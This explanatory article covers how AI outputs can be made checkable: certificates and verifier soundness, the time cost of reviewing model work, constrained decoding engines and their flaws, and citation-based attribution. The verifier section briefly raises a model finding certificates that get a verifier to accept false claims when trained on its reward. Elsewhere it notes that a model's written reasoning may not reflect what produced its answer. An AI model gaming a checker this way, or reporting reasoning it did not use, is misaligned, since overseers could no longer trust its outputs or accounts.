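# Making AI outputs checkable: structured generation, interpretability and architectures built for verification

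## What it means for an AI output to be checkable

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's output is checkable when someone can find out whether it is right with clearly less effort than redoing the task. Checkability is distinct from accuracy, and developers can make a system more useful by improving either. To make checking easier, researchers force outputs into fixed formats, attach sources to claims, have computers check proofs, and examine the internal workings of neural networks. Much of their vocabulary comes from the theory of computation and predates these AI systems.

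Most of the systems in question are language models. A language model is a neural network that continues a text, using a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network transforms these lists layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. It then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, producing a whole report one token at a time. Training sets the adjustable numbers. Developers first tune them until the network predicts the next token well across an enormous body of writing. Later they use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly, some procedure scores the attempts,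 and the training software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

A language model generates sentences without checking them against the facts, unless a developer adds a step that does so. The same computation produces true and false sentences, and both read equally smoothly, so readers need something other than fluency to judge whether a sentence is true.

### Verifiers, certificates and what they rest on

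Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, but checking a completed grid takes a minute or two. A person or a short program can check that every row, column and box contains the digits one to nine and that the grid matches the printed clues. Whoever or whatever accepts or rejects an output is the verifier. The rules and clues together are the specification, a precise statement of what an output must satisfy. The gap between solving and checking is far larger for factoring. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, where confirming the factors takes a split second but finding them is practically impossible. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, calls this gap the asymmetry of verification and links its growing importance to reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score attempts.

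Many answers can't be checked on their own, as a solved grid or a pair of factors can. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12. Anyone can see that 12 divides both numbers, but that doesn't show that no larger number does. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) uses this problem to explain certifying algorithms, programs that return a certificate along with the answer. The certificate is extra material that lets a verifier check the answer with less work than recomputing it. Here it is the pair 1 and −2, because 1 × 84 + (−2) × 36 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 divides the left-hand side, so it also divides 12 and cannot be larger than 12. The same check takes only a few operations even for numbers with thousands of digits, and the reader doesn't need to know how the program found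 its answer.

Programmers adopted the idea because their software had given wrong answers. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) recounts how early releases of LEDA, a software library for problems about graphs (networks of points joined by lines), wrongly reported that some graphs could not be drawn flat without lines crossing. Around 1995, the library's developers rewrote all its algorithms to return certificates.

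A verifier needs to be both complete and sound. If V(x, w) is its verdict on a claim x with certificate w, completeness means that for every true x, V accepts some w, and soundness means that for every false x, V rejects every w. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Soundness must hold even for certificates that nobody has thought of yet, including any that a model might find in training when it is rewarded for getting the verifier to accept.

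Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, apply these definitions to AI agents, models that use tools and work through many steps. They let the certificate be a conversation and allow the verifier a small probability of error. In one of their examples, an agent must show that two graphs differ by more than the names of their points. No one knows a general certificate for this that a verifier could check quickly. Instead, the verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs, scrambles the names of its points and asks the agent which graph it picked. If the graphs differ, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, it can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 23 times in a row is about one in eight million. Shu and colleagues built 100 test cases on this pattern and on simpler ones, and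 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 on average. In eight of the 40 cases that require a conversation, it found the right method but still failed to get a proof accepted. A rejection is therefore less informative than an acceptance, because it can mean either that the answer is wrong or that the certificate does not establish it.

An acceptance is only as reliable as the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a pass to mean what it is supposed to mean. One of the harder algorithms in LEDA pairs up points of a graph that are joined by a line, using each point at most once and making as many pairs as possible. Describing the algorithm and its code took 15 pages, while the checker fitted on one. The developers had assumed that anything so short must be right, but when Alkassar and colleagues tried to prove the checker correct, they found that it never tested whether the pairs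 were joined in the graph. Similarly, a sudoku checker that ignored the printed clues would accept any valid grid as the solution to any puzzle.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and the checks that followed showed how far people can reduce what they take on trust. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean users certified it within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiled without errors, and that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the vetted statement. The community also exported the raw proof to an inert file, so that malicious code in the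 original could not interfere, and several checkers written by different people in different programming languages accepted it. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes set theory, and somebody still had to read the formal statement and judge that it matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

A medical summary is much harder to check. Suppose a model condenses 200 pages of hospital records into one page for the next doctor. Nobody has a precise specification for a good summary, because what belongs in it depends on the patient and on what the doctor is about to decide. A reader can trace each sentence back to the record with some effort. Omissions are harder to check, because the reader must go through all 200 pages to establish that nothing important is missing, and that is most of the work of writing the summary.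 The record itself may also be wrong. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) describes the same problem in translation, where checking a paragraph properly means translating it, and expresses doubt that a second model helps much when checking is as hard as solving. This slightly understates the value of a second model, since two models that fail in different places do provide some evidence when they agree, though their agreement falls far short of a certificate.

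### Correct, checkable, reliable, transparent

People often conflate four properties when they call an AI output trustworthy. An answer is correct if it is true or meets its specification. It is checkable if a verifier can establish this with little effort. Average reliability is the share of a system's answers that are correct, so it doesn't apply to a single answer. The process behind an answer is transparent if a person can follow it.

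An AI output can be correct, checkable, transparent or from a reliable system without having any of the other three properties. If an unreliable model is asked whether an enormous number has an even or an odd count of prime factors, its unexplained answer will be correct half the time, but nobody can easily confirm it. A sudoku that the same model fills in wrongly is easy to check, but it is also unexplained and comes from an unreliable system. A translation system that gets 99 paragraphs in 100 right is reliable, but the hundredth paragraph is wrong, hard to check and produced by arithmetic that nobody can follow. A one-line rule that labels every patient over 65 as certain to return to hospital within ten years is transparent, but it is often wrong, and when it mislabels a patient, nobody can test the label today.

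Reliability is the property most easily mistaken for checkability, because a good track record is a reason to stop checking. But someone has to check outputs to build that record. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that to be 95 per cent confident that a system's error rate is below *q*, a user needs to audit roughly 3/*q* outputs without finding an error. For an error rate of one per cent, that is about 300 clean audits, all on the same kind of task.

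The Riemann proof shows that an output can be checkable and still far from transparent. The proof is correct, and anyone with enough computing power can confirm it, but understanding it is much harder. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models, and two days after the release it had reached 265 pages. Rubinstein (2026) writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this draft reduced the hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements but proved none of them outright, leaving that to the Lean code.

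### What a check is worth

A small model shows why the cost of checking matters so much. Suppose a task takes a person W minutes, checking an AI's answer takes C minutes, and the answer is right with probability *p*. The check never errs, and the person redoes a failed answer by hand. The person always pays C, and with probability 1 − *p* pays W on top, so the expected cost is

C + (1 − *p*)W.

Using the AI pays when this is less than W, which simplifies to C < *p*W.

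With W = 60, C = 30 and *p* = 0.8, the task takes an average of 30 + 12 = 42 minutes. A better model, with *p* = 0.9, reduces this to 36 minutes, while keeping the old model and halving the checking time reduces it to 27. Even with a model that never erred, the task would take 30 minutes if people kept checking the old way, which is longer than with the weaker model and the faster check. Faster checks also make less accurate models worth using, since the model has to be right more than half the time at C = 30 but only more than a quarter of the time at C = 15. This example somewhat overstates the benefit of faster checking because C starts out large. If a check took two minutes and the model were right half the time, halving C would save one minute, while raising accuracy by ten percentage points would save six.

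In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI put measured times into nearly the same formula. They collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare the work of AI models with that of human professionals. On the 220 tasks they analysed, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional if only the time to generate its answer is counted. But the experts preferred its work in only 39 per cent of cases, and when someone has to review every attempt and redo the losing ones, using GPT-5 is only 1.12 times as fast. The older GPT-4o won 12.5 per cent of the time, so *p*W was about 50 minutes, less than the 109 minutes needed for review, and using it made the work slower.

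Even GPT-5, the newer of the two models, dates from 2025, and stronger models win more often, but a higher win rate does not in itself shorten the review. Lijo points out that on these figures even a flawless model with GPT-5's speed could make the work at most 3.6 times as fast. Halving the review time would raise GPT-5's speedup from 1.12 to about 1.32, as much as raising its win rate from 39 to roughly 52 per cent. The inputs are rough because the review time comes from a grading exercise and the share of usable answers was probably higher than 39 per cent. When other experts looked again at GPT-5's losing attempts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

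When an answer fails, the person can ask for another instead of redoing the work by hand. If each attempt succeeds independently, the expected time becomes C/*p*, or 37.5 minutes in the first example. Halving C then saves as much time as doubling *p*, which is impossible when *p* is already 0.8. Independence is a generous assumption, however, because a model that fails because the task is beyond its ability will tend to fail again.

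The formula also leaves out that real verifiers miss errors and reject good answers, and that the loss from a missed error can far exceed W. Checking can also be more or less thorough. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to spend on checking, with each further bit of effort catching fewer additional errors. Finally, the formula treats all minutes alike, though thirty minutes of checking may tire a person more than thirty minutes of writing. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), a cognitive engineer compares checking to supervising a very fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and bears none of the responsibility.

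### Why better models can be harder to check

C often rises as models improve, because people give better models bigger jobs. In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, the programmer apenwarr (2026) describes a week-long software project that an engineer and an AI finish in a couple of hours. The result is too big to review in one piece, so the engineer has to split it up, and each piece waits about five hours for a colleague's approval. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes two diverging curves. Computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying it rises with the wait for feedback and the scarcity of people expert enough to judge. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so the cost of verifying the output can rise as errors become rarer.

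The evidence so far is one programmer's experience, an economic model and an inference from research on human inspectors, none of which measures how C changes from one generation of models to the next. A rising C is not necessarily a loss, since a week's project that takes a day to review still saves a lot of time. It becomes a problem when C grows faster than *p*W, which is most likely where checking means retracing the whole job.

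Where a formal certificate exists, greater capability can make an output easier to check. No person will read 17 million lines of Lean, but one of the independent checkers processed the exported proof in about 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to produce a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Hospital summaries can't be checked this way because nobody has a comparable formal language for them.

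### The questions a check can answer

Each check tests a particular property of an output, and an output that passes one check may fail another. A program can check the form of a hospital summary by confirming that every drug has a dose beside it, but all the doses may be wrong. If the summary says "allergic to penicillin" and links to the right page of the patient's record, a reader can confirm that the record supports that sentence, but checking links won't reveal an allergy that the summary omits. For a program that calculates doses, a proof checker can establish that no result ever exceeds the limit in its specification, but the limit itself may be wrong.

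Checking an output can mean checking whether its argument is sound, how it was produced, or which model produced it. A doctor may want to follow the steps from the test results to a suggested diagnosis, and can do so only if the steps are explicit and short enough to judge in the time available. Those written steps may not reflect the computation behind the answer. The model may have taken the diagnosis from a stray phrase in a nurse's note that its written reasoning doesn't mention. A hospital that has approved one model could ask for cryptographic proof that this model, and not a cheaper substitute, wrote a summary, though that model could still get a dose wrong.

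## Forcing outputs into a fixed format, and what that costs

Software that receives a language model's output usually needs it in a fixed format. A hospital's prescribing system might require each drug as a record in JSON, a common text format for data, with the name in quotation marks and the dose as a plain number. One missing quotation mark can make the record unreadable. Developers can describe the format in the prompt, but the model may still break it sometimes. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break the format. If the blocking software works correctly and the model finishes its output, the output will always pass a format check.

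### How constrained decoding works

The developer starts with either a schema, which lists a record's fields and the type of value each may hold, or a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid text. An engine compiles the schema or grammar into an automaton or a parser, a small program that tracks how far the output has progressed through the format.

Suppose a valid record looks like `{"drug": "warfarin", "dose_mg": 5}` and the model has written everything up to the last colon. The model gives every possible next token a probability, as usual. The engine allows only tokens that some further text could turn into a complete, valid record, so "5" and "50" qualify and "about" does not. It sets the probabilities of the disallowed tokens to zero, which is called masking, and divides the others by their sum so that they add up to one. If "50" had 0.3, "5" had 0.1 and "about" had 0.6,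 then "50" now has 0.75 and "5" has 0.25. The software picks one of them, the automaton moves forward, and the cycle repeats. The model can end its output only once the record is complete.

In symbols, if *p* is the model's probability for token *t* after the text *s*, the engine uses

*q*(*t* | *s*) = *p*(*t* | *s*) / Z(*s*) if *t* is allowed, and 0 otherwise,

where Z(*s*) is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens, 0.4 in the example.

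Constrained decoding doesn't change the model, but the engine needs access to the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that this ruled out OpenAI's models, because the company did not expose their probabilities. OpenAI and Google have since built constrained decoding into their own services.

Regular expressions describe the simplest formats, such as "four digits, a hyphen, two digits". An automaton with a fixed number of states can enforce them. It can't enforce brackets nested to any depth, because it would need a separate state for each possible number of open brackets. Context-free grammars can describe such nesting because their rules can refer to themselves. They cover JSON and most programming language syntax. To enforce one, the engine needs a parser with a stack, a memory that gains an item at each opening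 bracket and loses one at each closing bracket.

Enforcing a grammar is difficult in practice because a model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols. For a grammar, the word `true` or a whole number is a single symbol. A token may be part of a symbol (`tru`), a whole symbol or several symbols (`}]`). *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a grammar for sums. After the text "1", the number may be unfinished, because another digit may follow. The engine must also allow "+", which ends the number and continues the sum, but block ")", because no bracket is open. After "(1" it must allow ")" too. The engine therefore has to track the partly read symbol as well as the stack.

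The engine also has to check many tokens quickly. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3's about 262,000, and running the parser on each one would take seconds per step, so engines do much of the work in advance. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) introduced GreatGramma, a tool that stores which sequences of grammar symbols each token can produce after any partly read symbol. The parser then has to test only those sequences. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorts all possible parser stacks into a finite number of classes and stores a complete token mask for each, so the engine only has to classify the current stack to find its mask. On programming-language grammars, this computed masks up to 700 times as fast as earlier methods and let models run at nearly their unconstrained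 speed, although the preparation can take a long time for a complicated grammar.

### What the engines get wrong

Three of the main open-source engines are Outlines, XGrammar and llguidance. Outlines turns a schema into a regular expression and then into a finite automaton. XGrammar compiles a grammar in advance and stores its masks compactly. The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang offer XGrammar. llguidance, the engine inside the Guidance library, computes masks as generation proceeds.

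*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared these engines with the one in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and with the closed systems of OpenAI and Google. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, and the benchmark's code is hosted by the Guidance project. They collected nearly 10,000 schemas from public code and real services, and recorded whether each engine accepted the schema and whether the output then satisfied it. They also ran the official test suite for JSON schemas, which has 45 categories of example data marked as valid or invalid. The first three columns of figures below are for 1,240 difficult schemas with 100 to 500 fields each. The last two count the test-suite categories in which an engine made each kind of mistake at least once.

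| Engine | Schemas accepted | Schemas with valid output | Valid share of those accepted | Categories with valid data blocked | Categories with invalid data allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% | 7 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 63% | 18 | 7 |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% | 5 | 38 |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% | 16 | 8 |
| No constraint | 100% | 13% | 13% | – | – |

An engine is incomplete if it blocks valid data and unsound if it allows invalid data. XGrammar accepted more of the difficult schemas than any other engine, but it often enforced only part of a schema and relied on the model to follow the rest. OpenAI's system accepted only nine per cent of the difficult schemas but produced valid output for all those it accepted. Outlines failed mostly because it exceeded the test's time limits of 40 seconds for compiling a schema and 40 for generating the output.

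Constraints can also speed up generation. On a set of simpler schemas, the model took 15 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30 with Outlines and 6 with Guidance. Guidance inserts text without running the model wherever only one continuation is possible. All these figures date from January 2025. Simple schemas no longer cause much trouble, and in a September 2026 test on 14 of them, Outlines and XGrammar both produced valid output every time.

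Testing can't show that an engine is right for every output, because a schema usually permits infinitely many. Bhat and colleagues instead used Lean to prove that one algorithm, GreatGramma's checker, is sound and complete. After any text that can still be completed, it allows exactly the tokens that keep a valid completion possible. While writing the proof, they found a bug in the published version, which let the output end whenever the automaton was in its starting state. That rule was meant for the case where nothing had been written yet, but the automaton can return to its starting state later. For example, if the valid outputs are "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on, the automaton is back in that state after "ab", so the engine would have accepted "ab" as a finished output.

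The proof's most restrictive condition is that a whitespace character can separate any two symbols without changing the meaning. This may fail for Python and the configuration language YAML, where indentation matters. Bhat and colleagues proved that a simplified form of JSON meets all the conditions, and users of other grammars must prove the same for theirs. The proof also takes the lexer and parser, the two programs that read the format, as given, so someone still has to make sure they describe the format the user wants.

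### Type systems

A program can obey the grammar of its language and still fail to compile, for example by passing a number to a function that needs text. A language's type system sets the rules for which kinds of value can go where. Context-free grammars generally can't express these rules, because whether a piece of code is allowed depends on what the program declared earlier. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) had six open models write programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. On average, 94 per cent of the compilation errors were type errors and six per cent were syntax errors.

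Their engine enforces the types during generation. In one of their examples, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` needs text. An ordinary compiler can't check this code because it judges only finished programs, and the code could still be completed correctly. The engine checks whether the unfinished expression can become text by searching through the operations available on a number, then those available on the results, and so on. Since `.toString()` turns a number into text, the engine allows it and blocks `, 10)`, which would pass the number unconverted. Running this search on the whole vocabulary was so slow that every test program timed out. The engine instead checks only the token the model picks, and has it pick again if that token fails. Even with the smallest model, the first pick passed 99.4 per cent of the time.

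When the models wrote programs from a description, type constraints removed 75 per cent of the compilation errors on one set of problems and 56 per cent on another. Perfect enforcement of syntax alone would have removed nine and five per cent. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only about 3.5 per cent in relative terms. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6 to 81.8 per cent on the first set. When the models had to repair programs that hadn't compiled, the relative gain was 37 per cent. Generation took 39 to 52 per cent longer with the constraints. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Mündler and colleagues expected stronger ones to make fewer type errors on problems this simple, so the gains there are probably smaller now. Types also don't determine what a program computes, so showing that it computes the right thing still takes tests or a proof.

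Blocking a token can also lead the model to produce strange output. In one case, the engine stopped CodeLlama 34B from calling `.sort` on a number, because numbers have no such method. The model called `.toString` instead, then kept chaining string operations and never finished the program.

### How masking shifts probabilities

The model that never finished its program is an extreme case of a general problem. At each step, masking checks only whether a valid completion exists, not how likely the model is to produce one. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and each has a single valid continuation. The model produces that continuation with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B.

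Without constraints, the model produces the valid text that starts with A with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the one that starts with B with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The remaining 0.82 goes to invalid text. A user who generated many outputs and kept only the valid ones would see the two equally often. With masking, the engine allows both A and B at the first step because both can lead to valid text, and the model picks A 90% of the time. At the second step, the engine blocks invalid continuations, which raises the probability of the valid one after A from 0.1 to 1. As a result, 90% of the outputs start with A and 10% start with B.

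The gap between the model's own probabilities and those under masking can be wider. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that allows 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If the model gives every five-digit string the same probability, 00000 should make up one in 17 of the valid outputs. Under masking it comes up half the time, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the mask then allows only zeros.

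Grammar-aligned decoding is the repair. It aims for the model's own distribution over complete outputs, restricted to the valid ones. To get there, the software has to multiply the probability of each allowed token by the chance that the model, left to itself, would go on to finish validly:

*p*(*t* | *s*, valid) ∝ *p*(*t* | *s*) × *c*(*s*, *t*).

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls *c* the expected future grammaticality. In the example, *c* is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so both get a weight of 0.09 and are equally likely. Computing *c* exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is infeasible for texts of ordinary length.

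Rejection sampling generates whole outputs and discards the invalid ones. This gives the right distribution without computing *c*, but it can be very slow. Even the small example would take between five and six attempts on average to produce one valid output. ASAp (Park and colleagues, 2024) records the invalid paths it has sampled and subtracts their probability, so its estimate of *c* improves with every sample. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp slows down badly when outputs can be invalid in many different ways, because it has to sample each of them first. ASAp's early samples are also distorted, because it draws them by masking. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) fixes the distortion by drawing each sample through rejection while skipping paths already found to be invalid.

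Özgü and colleagues estimate *c* in advance. For a given grammar, they have the model write 1,000 unconstrained outputs, record which are valid, and train a very small network to predict validity from the parser's state and the next token. On grammars for database queries and for a logic notation, their method came four to five times closer to the target than plain masking, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions, and took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking and, on average, was further from the target.

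None of these methods changes the model's own probabilities, so matching those probabilities more closely improves answers only where they favour good answers. If the correct answer in the example is the text that starts with A, masking produces it 90 per cent of the time and grammar-aligned decoding only half the time. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model directly for output quality under a grammar. The reward is high when a frozen reference model assigns the output a high probability given the input and can also reconstruct the input from the output. On three tasks, this scored an average of 9.8 points higher than ordinary masked generation, with no extra overhead when the model is in use.

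### Does forcing a format make answers worse?

Researchers have argued about whether strict formats hurt model performance since *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that they made models worse at reasoning tasks. It also found that a strict format could help with classification by limiting the model to the possible answers. When models answered freely first and then converted the answer to the required format, they did about as well as in free text.

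*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of accuracy to the mask. When a model would naturally start with "The answer is", an opening brace has very low probability. Z, the total probability the model gives to the permitted tokens, is then close to zero, and the engine has to override the model. The paper shows that each step adds log(1/Z) to the distance between what the model would have written and what it does write, and that these amounts accumulate over the output. In one example, a model asked to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and answer in JSON gives 27 under constrained decoding, which is the value of 2*x* − 1. The proposed remedy is draft-conditioned decoding, in which the model first writes an unconstrained draft and then produces the JSON with the draft in view. The draft makes the required tokens more likely, so the mask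 changes less, and the model gives the correct answer, 14. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent. Average accuracy across six models and four datasets rose from 32.9 to 43.5 per cent.

But a draft both raises Z and gives the model room to work the problem out. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of the mask from that of the request. It compared free answers with answers to a prompt that asked for a format, then added the mask while keeping the prompt the same. Across six open models, three reasoning benchmarks and four formats, the request alone lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6, a bit under a third of the total loss. Of the 39 combinations with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed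 one before the mask was added. Answering freely and reformatting in a second pass recovered most of the loss.

Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested lost little or nothing from the request, even though they were small, cheap models rather than their makers' best. This suggests that training can remove most of the problem. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on competition mathematics when the mask enforced a grammar for XML, another data format, although it did well in JSON. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Its predecessor didn't have this trouble with the same prompt. Lee and colleagues think it likely that OpenAI had optimised the newer model's training in structured output for JSON, and that this training didn't carry over to other formats.

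Small differences in the request can matter as much as the choice of format. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed only the name of the field that held the reasoning, from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81.3 to 89.1 per cent, but Llama-3.2-3B fell from 60.5 to 48.5. A field name becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it also works as an instruction. Researchers who don't hold such details fixed can easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the mask. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

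Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, make the strongest case for the mask. They distinguish three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes only the structure of the output, a validity constraint also rules out impossible answers, and a reasoning constraint restricts how the model may reason. They then prove that masking the answer can't lower the chance of a correct one, provided that the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. Write Y for the correct answer as a sequence of T tokens, and Z₁ to Z_T for the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step on the way to it. Then

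P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y),

because no Z is larger than one. The first assumption is that the correct answer satisfies the constraint, since otherwise the engine blocks it and its probability drops to zero. For the masked probability to be strictly higher, a second assumption is needed: somewhere on the path to Y, the mask must remove a token to which the model gave some probability.

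This is compatible with the distortion described earlier. Suppose the correct answer is the text that starts with B, which has probability 0.09 without constraints. Both tokens are allowed at the first step, so Z₁ = 1, and at the second Z₂ = 0.9. Masking raises the probability to 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.10, as the inequality requires, but grammar-aligned decoding would give 0.50. Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with a single unconstrained attempt, in which every invalid output counts as a failure. The distortion appears in a comparison with retrying until the output is valid.

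In experiments on ten open models, format constraints alone often changed little, while validity constraints helped consistently. The largest gain from a validity constraint, 17.4 percentage points, came on a task that involved joining the last letters of four names. Llama3-8B got 53.6 per cent right both without constraints and with a format constraint, and 71.0 per cent when the answer also had to be exactly four letters long. In one typical case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", which the constraint changed to "oyaa". Reasoning constraints gave mixed results. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition problems by 6.6 points.

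The two groups also scored malformed answers differently, which explains part of their disagreement about the mask. Lee and colleagues used a second program to look for the answer in outputs that didn't parse, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted those outputs as wrong. Under the stricter rule, Gemma2-9B scored zero on GSM8K when it had to write JSON without constraints, because it almost never kept exactly to the format. With constraints it scored 86.7 per cent. Most of that jump probably comes from the scoring, not better arithmetic, but the gain still matters to anyone whose software rejects malformed records. The inequality also holds the reasoning fixed, while Lee and colleagues' mask was active as the model reasoned inside the format.

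On balance, the evidence suggests that most of the loss comes from making a model reason inside a format, and the mask does little harm if it covers only the final answer. A developer can let the model reason freely and apply the mask at the end, which added fewer than 15 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The exceptions are formats that a particular model handles badly, as GPT-5.4 nano did with XML, and schemas that don't allow the right answer.

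### Valid is not the same as true

A program can check almost instantly whether a record fits its schema, so constrained decoding mainly helps by reducing failed attempts. It also puts the output in separate fields, which makes further checks easier to automate, but the values in those fields can still be wrong.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured whether outputs fitted their schemas separately from whether their contents were accurate, using five small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters). Without constraints, between 79 and 100 per cent of a model's outputs fitted their schemas. When Outlines or XGrammar constrained the output, all of them did. The accuracy of the contents also rose, but not always to a perfect score. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, went from 0.87 to 0.94 on a scale from zero to one.

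Enforcing the schema removed some content errors along with the format errors. Two models had copied prices from a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Once the engine allowed only digits there, the values were correct. Other errors remained. One task called for two actions, a web search and an email with the results. Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search, with or without constraints, and this passed because the schema required only at least one action. Under XGrammar, Llama-3.2-1B produced both actions, fit the schema and got full marks from an automatic score of the contents, but its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan's study used only 14 hand-made tasks and no large model, so it can't show how common such failures are. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also scores whether the values are right as well as whether the output fits the schema.

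A constraint can even force an error. If a hospital record doesn't mention a dose and the schema requires a number, every valid output contains an invented dose. This violates Nguyen and colleagues' first assumption, because the correct answer, that the dose is unknown, isn't permitted. Without the constraint, the model might have written "not stated" in the dose field, and the prescribing system would have rejected the record and alerted someone. The developer can avoid forcing the error by allowing "unknown" as a value, although the model may still fill in a number.

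### Constraints that carry meaning

Better constraints would rule out wrong content as well as wrong form. Type systems already do a little of this for code, as do validity constraints such as a fixed number of letters. A prescribing system could limit each dose to the safe range for the drug, or to the doses that appear in the patient's record.

To mask a token, the engine has to establish from unfinished text that no acceptable ending could follow it, which gets harder as the property being checked gets more complex. This is easy for a range of numbers, but for types, Mündler and colleagues needed a search and covered only part of TypeScript. Many other properties can be checked only on the finished output, so the natural method is to let the model finish, run the check and try again if it fails. A constraint on meaning is worth building only if it works better than this method.

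A convincing test of constrained generation would use current models and compare it with generating, checking and retrying, using the same prompt, scoring and computing time for both. Constrained generation would have to produce fewer wrong values, with correct answers that the constraint blocked counted as errors. Format constraints would still miss some errors, as in Chavan's email task. A schema that demands two actions would guarantee that the model produces two, and a minimum length would rule out an empty email, but to reject "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." the engine would need a specification of what the email has to tell its reader.

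## Tying each claim to a source

Nobody can write a complete specification for most prose, but a source can serve as part of one. Attribution links each claim in an output to a source that supports it. The source is a limited certificate, because checking the claim against it shows only that the two agree.

### Two measures of attribution

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that later audits have adapted. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement.

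| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| She takes warfarin and metformin. | 3 and 8 | Page 3 lists only warfarin, page 8 only metformin |
| She is allergic to penicillin. | 41 | A note of the allergy |
| Her kidney function was normal in March. | 60 and 75 | Page 60 has the normal result, page 75 is a chest X-ray |
| She stopped smoking in 2019. | 112 | A letter about her hip |

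Pages 3 and 8 together fully support the first sentence, so three of the four sentences have full support and recall is 75 per cent. Of the six citations, those to pages 41 and 60 each fully support their sentence. Those to pages 3 and 8 also count, because Liu and colleagues give credit for partial support when citations jointly cover a sentence that none of them covers alone. The citations to the X-ray and the letter support nothing, so precision is 4/6, or 67 per cent.

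A model could raise recall by citing all 200 pages after every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. Neither measure accounts for what the summary leaves out.

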